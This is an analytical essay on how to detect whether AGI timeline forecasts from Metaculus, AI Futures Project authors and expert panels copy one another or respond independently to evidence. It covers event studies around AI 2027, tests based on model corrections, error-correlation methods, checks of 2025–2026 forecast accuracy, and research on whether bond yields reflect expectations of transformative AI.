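*AI 2027* is the obvious report to test because millions of people heard about it and its title contains a date. Wiblin thinks the coverage "definitely shifted the vibes". An event study would compare the crowd's median just before and just after publication on 3 April 2025, estimate how far the median would have moved without the report, and attribute the rest of the change to the report.

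No formal event study of *AI 2027* appears to exist. In Wiblin's account, the crowd forecasts closest to its publication were July 2031, three months before, and November 2033, nine months after. The crowd moved away from 2027 over that year, but so much else happened that we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about the first few weeks after publication. Metaculus keeps the history of its forecasts, so a researcher could repeat the comparison with daily figures.

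The researcher would first have to decide which date the crowd might have copied. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began the first draft in January 2024. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The crowd already agreed with Lifland, so a reader who deferred to him would have seen no reason to move, while one who took 2027 from the title would have thought the crowd's date about four years too late.

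Two other events close to the publication of *AI 2027* could have persuaded Metaculus users that AGI was closer. METR published its paper on time horizons on 19 March 2025, 15 days before the report, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April, 13 days after it. A window short enough to exclude o3's release gives users less than two weeks to respond to the report.

The Metaculus date also responds slowly because people who haven't updated still count towards it. Suppose a different ten people out of 1,900 update each week, and a report persuades each of them to move their date one year earlier. Their combined weight would be about 11% after one week, 38% after four and 76% after twelve, so the crowd's date would have moved earlier by a little over one month, about four and a half months and about nine months respectively.

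At that pace, *AI 2027* would have had about 20% of its eventual effect by the time o3 came out 13 days later. METR's paper would have had 22% of its effect before *AI 2027* appeared and another 16% during those 13 days. If the two were equally persuasive, METR's paper would account for nearly half of the movement in that period.

The effect would also be small. If the crowd eventually closed a tenth of a four-year gap, as in the IMF comparison, its date would move by about five months, with one of those months showing before o3. When the same question had only 298 forecasters, its median moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week after almost 18 new forecasts. The median should be steadier with 1,900 forecasters, but a one-month movement could easily be chance.

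### Why the order of two changes proves little

Even if the daily figures showed the crowd's forecast moving to an earlier date in the week after *AI 2027* was published, the crowd could have been responding to METR's paper, which *AI 2027* also used. Writers who follow AI full-time may respond to a measurement within days, while volunteers may take weeks. The crowd's forecast would then move after the experts', even though neither group had looked at the other's.

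Copying is also possible when the crowd forecast moves before the report, because experts' views often reach people before the report does. Kokotajlo wrote publicly in February 2025 that his median had moved to 2028. Lifland had changed his date in December 2024 after seeing early results from the timelines model, four months before the report came out on 3 April. A Metaculus user who knew these people could have copied them before then.

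Publishing schedules also affect which forecasts appear to move first. Metaculus users could respond to the winter's coding agents in December, whereas AI Futures published its response in its quarterly update of April 2026. If Metaculus users did respond in December, the experts would seem to have followed the crowd.

A statistical method could at least estimate when the crowd changed its mind, without a researcher choosing the date in advance. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay developed one in *Kairosis* to improve crowd forecasts and tested it on 650 Metaculus questions. For each moment in a question's history, it calculates how likely it is that the forecasts before and after came from different distributions. It combines this with a starting assumption that favours recent breaks to give a probability for each possible date of the last big change.

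On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method found a probable break in early August 2017, coinciding with news that his campaign had handed documents to a Senate committee investigating Russian interference. Hassoun and colleagues call the news a plausible explanation but say the link "obviously cannot be ascertained". Their data doesn't identify individual forecasters, so a break could also occur because different people were forecasting.

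The method would have little data to work with for *AI 2027*. Hassoun and colleagues assume that a typical break leads about ten people to update, and at ten updates a week there would be only about 19 forecasts between the report and the release of o3. They have also tested the method mainly on yes/no questions and have only preliminary results for questions about quantities. The method might distinguish a change in the crowd's forecasts in March from one in May, but probably not a change on 2 April from one on 5 April.

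Following the same people over time would solve the problem of changing membership. The Forecasting Research Institute did this by comparing only LEAP panelists who answered both times. Among these experts, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and newcomers can't have caused the increase. Metaculus could use its user accounts to do the same for AGI forecasts.

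### What forecasters give as their reasons

Forecasters' comments can give reasons for a change that the dates alone don't show. In a 2022 comment on the weakly general AI question, one Metaculus user explained that they had doubted anyone would bother to build a single system that could both handle language and play games. After DeepMind announced Gato, which did both, the user moved their date from 2034 to 2026. The crowd's date before the news was 2042, so the user was moving further away from it. In the same comment, the user wrote that they tend to "defer somewhat to the community".

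Kokotajlo and Lifland have published reasons for many of their own changes.

| Forecaster and date | Change in median AGI date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | He and the crowd had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| Lifland, mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| Lifland, December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from the timelines model; high scores on RE-Bench |
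| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Lifland, July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model; evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | 2028 to end of 2029 | Announced after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose analysis he recommended |
| Lifland, November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |

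Colleagues clearly influenced these two, although partly through arguments that they could check. Kokotajlo's February change is hard to classify even with his explanation. He writes that the argument convinced him, but probably because recent events, such as disappointing results from training larger models, had already shaped his intuitions.

Influence can also travel through several people. In August 2025 Redwood Research published Greenblatt's reasons for now thinking AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. He had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August, but progress had been slower. Greenblatt was responding to METR's data, and Kokotajlo changed his forecast later that month after talking to Greenblatt. Someone who saw only the two changes might count them as separate responses to the data.

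Forecasters don't always remember why they changed a forecast. Lifland says he has forgotten the exact reasons for his changes in early and mid-2024, even though forecasting is his job and he was writing only about two years later. A Metaculus user who spends a minute on an update between other questions will probably remember less.

Forecasters can use other people's numbers as reference points when describing their own views. In a LessWrong discussion of the April 2026 forecasts, under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his own numbers more carefully, he decided that he was close to Lifland on both milestones and that his first description had been wrong. A survey would probably have recorded his first answer, even though the second is better evidence of what he thinks.

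Comments from many users would be more informative than these few examples. A researcher could sort the comments on the AGI questions by whether they mention a measurement, an argument or somebody's date, and check whether users who mentioned a date moved their own forecasts towards it. This would find some definite cases of copying, but it would miss people who copy without saying so and wrongly include people who cite a report to support a view they already held.

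### Comparing questions with and without a published number

A report usually gives numbers for only some events. Suppose a new report predicts automated coding in 2028, while the crowd expects it in 2032, and doesn't mention automated legal work. Over the following month, the crowd's date for coding moves ten months earlier and its date for legal work moves four months earlier. If other news about AI would have moved both dates equally, the extra six months are an estimate of the report's effect.

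The assumption about news is the weak point because authors tend to give numbers for the events that people are most excited about, and forecasts for those events may move more even without a report. Readers could also extend the report's optimism to legal work on their own, which would make the estimated effect too small.

A better test uses events that the report expects later than the crowd does. Good news about AI should move all the crowd's dates earlier, whereas copying should move each date towards the report's, making some earlier and others later. With enough questions, a researcher could estimate how far the crowd moves towards the report's date on each one, after allowing for the shift common to all of them.

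*AI 2027* makes predictions about Chinese politics, a subject that neither METR's paper nor the release of o3 concerned. In its scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together around the middle of 2026 and makes a major effort to acquire computing power. If forecasts of that kind of consolidation rose in April 2025, the report would be a much more likely cause than METR's paper or o3. Testing this would require a suitable forecasting question that was already open, and forecasters who had seen no other news about China's plans that month.

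Comparing questions still wouldn't show whether readers were persuaded by a report or deferred to its authors. A reader may raise their estimate of the chance of Chinese consolidation because *AI 2027* makes a good case for it, or because its authors believe it. Metaculus could distinguish the two by showing some randomly chosen users a report's number and others its argument with the number removed.

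### Corrections as a test

Sometimes a published figure changes only because somebody has found a mistake in it. Only forecasters who relied on the figure should then change their forecasts. Most other events in AI change the evidence and the experts' opinions together.

Whether a correction can help detect copying depends on what was wrong. If METR corrects a measurement, everyone who used it should change their forecasts, including people who worked alone, so the changes would show that forecasters used the same information but not that they copied each other. If a modeller corrects a mistake in a model, people who adopted the model's date should change their forecasts, but people who drew their own conclusions from METR's data should not.

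METR provided a test of the first kind in March 2026, when it changed how it calculated time horizons and cut recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, the cut delays every later projected milestone by about six weeks.

The delay is longer if the correction also flattens the trend. Suppose the time horizon appeared to double three times in the past year, and the correction lowers only the newest value, by the full 20%. The corrected time horizon doubled only about 2.7 times, or once every four and a half months. For a forecaster waiting for ten more doublings, the expected wait rises from 40 months to about 46.

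The published dates show no such delay. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in early April, lists four main changes to its forecasts, and METR's March correction isn't among them. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5, because newly tested models had kept up a fast pace. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. These larger changes would have hidden any effect of the correction.

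The Metaculus date for general AI also moved slightly earlier between January and June. Its users may still have taken METR's correction into account, since it would have delayed their dates by a few months at most and they were seeing impressive new systems at the same time. METR's chart was one of the main reasons that AI Futures changed its dates, but it didn't change Wiblin's because he had already expected a doubling about every four months.

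The second kind of correction followed a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027* that a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published in June 2025. In July Lifland, who co-wrote the model, moved his median from 2031 to 2033. He cited both corrections to the model and new evidence from a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

The known coding mistake made the median of one version of the model about nine months too early. If the crowd gave the model a weight of 0.1, fixing the mistake would have moved the crowd's date later by less than a month, too little to detect. With a weight of 0.8, like that of the nine readers, the date would have moved by about seven months. The test could detect heavy copying but not light copying, and only if daily readings from June and July showed a clear change. The crowd's date did move later over 2025, but the disappointments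 that Wiblin describes could explain the whole shift.

News coverage of Kokotajlo's forecast provides another test. Around the start of 2026, the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that he had moved it later. According to AI Futures Project, some articles compared the year he had once thought most likely with a new median, and some gave him a date that came from Lifland's settings in the model. The reported date was therefore later than the one he believed. Forecasters who relied on the news to copy him should have moved their forecasts further than those who read what he wrote. Daily forecasts and comments from those weeks might show whether they did.

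Wiblin also revised a claim. In January 2026 he told his audience that more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from longer thinking, and that the cost of this would limit progress. He partly withdrew the point in July because Redwood Research had found that the cost of having AI complete METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of hiring a person. This was one of five reasons he gave for expecting AGI sooner. The finding didn't reflect any change in what AI could do, so anyone who had made their forecast later because of his January claim had good reason to undo that change. However, his audience's forecasts aren't on record.

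Named forecasters who say which model they used are more promising subjects than the Metaculus crowd. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers has published a simplified version of AI Futures' timelines model. In August, AI Futures replaced an approximation that would have made its model predict automated coding too early. If the simplified model uses the same approximation, its forecasts are also too early, and correcting it would move them later without any news about AI. A forecaster who had worked independently of METR's measurements would have no reason to change their forecast.

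## Checks against outcomes and asset prices

A correction to a model can show who relied on it, but not whether anyone's forecasts were right. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many of the forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

### What people forecast for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025. Cotra ranked third for accuracy and Wildeford fourteenth. The AI Digest had recruited most of the respondents. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

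| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 41% |
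| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench and public concern.

Part of the revenue error probably came from the survey itself, which gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, removing 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. Hundreds of people could have made both mistakes without seeing anyone else's forecast.

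Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges did, so these respondents were only slightly overconfident. On revenue, only 58% of 111 ranges did. If each range had an independent 80% chance of containing the answer, a result that low would almost never happen. The respondents' errors on revenue were clearly related, whatever the reason.

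One piece of news could reverse the direction of the crowd's error. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3's results, and about 10% above it afterwards. OpenAI had reported a score of about 25% for o3, but Epoch's own test gave about 19%, so anyone who relied on the announcement started from a figure that was too high.

### Which groups expected too little

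Over a longer period, most groups underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including those he made as a member of the LEAP panel.

| What they forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, who was higher than most | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
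| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding) score, end of 2026 | Todd, who was well above average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
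| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, with events moving 70–90% as quickly as in its scenario, but even its revenue figure was too low. Todd's own forecasts were far too low on the two benchmarks, while his forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

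The AI Digest's respondents are an exception on FrontierMath. They correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, whereas most LEAP panelists expected less than Todd's 32% by the end of 2026. The two groups may have read many of the same reports, but their errors were very different.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several of them depend on the same improvements in AI, so his list may exaggerate how often people underestimated the pace of AI progress. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

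None of these scores shows whose AGI date is best. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39). Someone can also expect both rapid benchmark gains and a late date for AGI if they think benchmarks reveal little about real work. Epoch's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades and differs from Lifland mainly on this point.

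### How one surprise misleads people who work alone

Todd says his forecasts were low because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to its older pace. He often forecast something in between, and the faster pace continued. The same reason could apply to many other people.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. In a year, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 on the old trend or 8 on the new one. A forecaster who is unsure which trend will hold and averages the two numbers of doublings predicts a factor of 5.1. If the faster trend continues, that forecast is 36% too low. A thousand forecasters who reasoned this way independently would all make the same error, and their forecasts would also be too low on every other question that depended on the trend.

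Most groups' forecasts were too slow, but that doesn't show how they arrived at them. If the thousand forecasters had copied the figure of 5.1 from a single report, their errors would look exactly the same.

### Removing the common surprise

A better test asks whether people who read the same sources still make similar errors after the surprise that affected everyone has been taken out. It has four steps:

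1. For each question, calculate everyone's error and the average error.
2. Subtract the average error from each person's error.
3. For each pair of people, calculate how strongly the remainders correlate across questions.
4. Compare pairs who had read the same sources with pairs who hadn't.

Suppose 20 people forecast four benchmark scores. Ann and Bob have read the same expert report, and Carl hasn't. The table gives their errors in percentage points, with each error minus the average in brackets.

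| Benchmark | Average error | Ann | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −20 | −12 (+8) | −15 (+5) | −16 (+4) |
| Mathematics | −50 | −57 (−7) | −58 (−8) | −46 (+4) |
| Using a computer | −10 | −4 (+6) | −1 (+9) | −14 (−4) |
| Cybersecurity | −30 | −37 (−7) | −36 (−6) | −34 (−4) |

Before the subtraction, Ann's errors correlate with both Bob's and Carl's at more than 0.99, because mathematics surprised all three much more than computer use did. Afterwards, the correlation is 0.95 for Ann and Bob but 0.07 for Ann and Carl. The remaining correlation between Ann and Bob reflects the report or something else they share.

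The outcome cancels out in this calculation. A person's error is their forecast minus the outcome, and the average error is the average forecast minus the same outcome. Subtracting the average error from the person's error leaves the person's forecast minus the average forecast. This avoids the problem with yes/no questions, where shared outcomes make even unrelated forecasters' errors correlate. Researchers could therefore run the test on AGI dates today if forecasters gave dates for several milestones. They would need outcomes only to find out whether a shared source had made its readers more or less accurate.

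The test can't detect the influence of a source that everyone has read. If all 20 people had given the report the same weight, its influence would be part of the average, and subtracting the average would remove it along with the surprise. The test also can't detect a report that makes its readers more optimistic by the same amount on every question, because constant differences don't affect a correlation. A researcher could check for that by comparing readers' average forecasts with other people's.

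Ann and Bob may have picked the same report because they already thought alike, in which case their forecasts would have been similar without it. Comparing their forecasts before and after they read it would help show whether the report made them more similar.

### Whether the published data allow the test

The published results aren't detailed enough to show whether reading the same reports made forecasts more alike. Epoch's review gives medians, average scores and the share of ranges that contained the answer, but it doesn't link individual forecasts to what people had read. There are also only seven numerical questions. Even if two people's answers were unrelated, their correlation across seven questions would typically be about 0.4 above or below zero by chance. Pooling many pairs would help only partly, since everyone answered the same seven questions. Todd compares groups, which hides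 differences between individuals.

LEAP is more promising because the Forecasting Research Institute has individual forecasts on many questions and asks panelists to explain them. Its averages don't show how much individual forecasts vary. For example, of the people who rated AI's impact by 2040 twice, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. A researcher could group panelists by the reports and measurements they cite, then check whether those who cite the same ones differ from the average in the same direction. As with Metaculus comments, this would miss influences that people don't mention.

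The Institute's 2022 tournament would allow an even better comparison, because participants made forecasts alone before discussing them with their teams. If teammates' differences from the average forecast became more alike after the discussions, and those of people on different teams didn't, the discussions would be the likely cause. Results on the tournament's short-range AI questions could then show whether discussion made teammates more accurate or led them into the same mistakes.

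### Why AGI should raise interest rates

The investors who set bond prices mostly don't write timeline reports. A bond's real yield is the yearly return, after inflation, to someone who buys it today and holds it until it pays out. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real yields, whether they expected it to go well or badly.

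Chow and colleagues assume that if AI goes well, world output will grow by more than 30% a year, and that if it goes badly, it will cause human extinction. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect extinction also have little reason to save. In both cases, people save less and borrow more, so real interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

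A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and people are otherwise equally happy to spend now or later. Suppose also that growth is 2% a year, but AGI may raise it to 30% ten years from now.

| Chance that AGI raises growth in ten years | Real yield on a 20-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
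| 100% | 15.2% |

A ten-year bond pays out before growth speeds up, so it yields 2% in every row. An observer could in principle compare bonds of different lengths to work out when investors expect AGI. But a 10% chance of AGI adds only half a percentage point to the 20-year yield, which other changes in the economy could easily hide. A 10% chance of extinction in ten years would add about the same amount, so an observer can't tell from the yield whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

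Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But none of these countries has come close to 30% growth, so applying the results to AGI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth should raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices further.

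Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post. They noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Some timeline forecasters have since adopted the first explanation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% and a 30-year rate of 1.6% as evidence against AGI within 20 years. The one-year rate is irrelevant because a one-year loan ends long before 2043. Since the report already uses interest rates as evidence, low rates can't also independently confirm its forecast.

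### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested the theory in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by measuring how American government bond yields changed around 30 AI model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They compared yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and repeated the calculation with randomly chosen dates.

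Bond yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. By Chow and colleagues' argument, yields should have risen if the releases made AGI seem closer. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi also compared yields with the Metaculus date for general AI. The date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13, and yields fell reliably only around the 17. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, ten-year inflation-protected yields tended to fall when the date moved earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two changes. With 30 trading days on each side, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

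Bond traders are unlikely to have copied Metaculus, so if the link is real, both groups were probably responding to the same news. But the evidence for the link is weaker than the number of releases (30) suggests. More than half of the release dates were in 2025, and many of their windows overlap. For example, two releases on 30 and 31 January 2025 count as separate observations, even though their windows cover almost the same days.

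The results also depend on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and barely changed overall. Metaculus dates moved similarly around both types. Yields did not differ meaningfully between releases where the Metaculus date moved earlier and those where it moved later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result.

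An earlier version of the American study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), gives another reason for doubt. It reported declines in yields of more than 0.12 percentage points around releases in 2023 and 2024, but the changes were no larger than usual if their direction was ignored. If traders had learned an unusual amount about the future from new models, yields should have moved more than usual. Björkegren also points out that the declines add up to an implausibly large total of 1.5 percentage points, when long-term yields averaged about 4.25%.

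### Other forces that move rates

Real interest rates have risen, which could look like support for short timelines. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the "natural" rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020, while Metaculus' forecasts for the arrival of AGI have moved much earlier.

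Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in their four measures of the natural rate during three-day windows around AI releases. The measures fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so AI releases don't explain the rise. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings accounted for none of it. They call the rise a puzzle. Investors could still have gradually changed their minds about AI between releases, but a match between rising rates and earlier AGI dates isn't enough to show that they did.

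### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The changes in belief would have to be large, adding up over 30 releases to 1.5 percentage points less growth a year, or a fall of 2.9 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi accept that this seems surprising and discuss several other explanations.

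AGI may not enrich the people who buy safe bonds. If it makes their labour less valuable while shareholders get richer, they have more reason to save. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) predicts an interest rate of about 35% once AI has raised growth to 30%. It uses Cotra's timeline as one possible input, so a forecaster who relied on the resulting rates would also be relying on her dates.

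Faster growth could also make American government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully took this into account, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. If this explanation were right, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

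Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI creates new products that people badly want, for example, they may still value an extra dollar highly when they are rich, and so save for that time. Even Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

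### What agreement between prices and forecasts would show

If long-term real yields rose whenever AGI forecasts moved earlier, and nothing else explained the rise, the traders' agreement would give the forecasts some support, because traders lose money when they are wrong. But some traders have presumably seen METR's chart or *AI 2027*, and a trader who bets on a report's date adds only a judgement that the report is convincing. Bond prices would be separate evidence about AGI only if they reflected something the forecasters didn't know, such as unpublished orders for computer chips.

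Low yields alongside early AGI forecasts would be equally hard to interpret. Traders might expect AGI later than the forecasters do, or expect it soon but think it will lower rates. Most may have no view on AGI. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, covers why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. An investor who expects AGI can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. Like a trader in AGI contracts, the investor may also have little use for the winnings. A small group of investors who expect AGI might therefore have little effect on bond prices.

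Economists disagree about whether AGI would raise or lower bond yields, so almost any change in yields can be explained by traders expecting AGI. Someone who thinks the two directions are equally likely learns nothing about traders' beliefs from a fall in yields alone. Researchers could make the test stricter by stating before a release which bonds should move, and in which direction, if the release makes AGI seem closer.

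The evidence from releases also gives no date to compare with the forecasts. If traders had changed their minds about when AGI would arrive, bonds maturing before that date should have reacted differently from bonds maturing after it. Around the releases where the Metaculus date moved earlier, yields on ordinary government bonds fell by similar amounts at all maturities, and yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at the shortest maturity. That maturity is two years, well before the Metaculus date for general AI at almost any point in the study.
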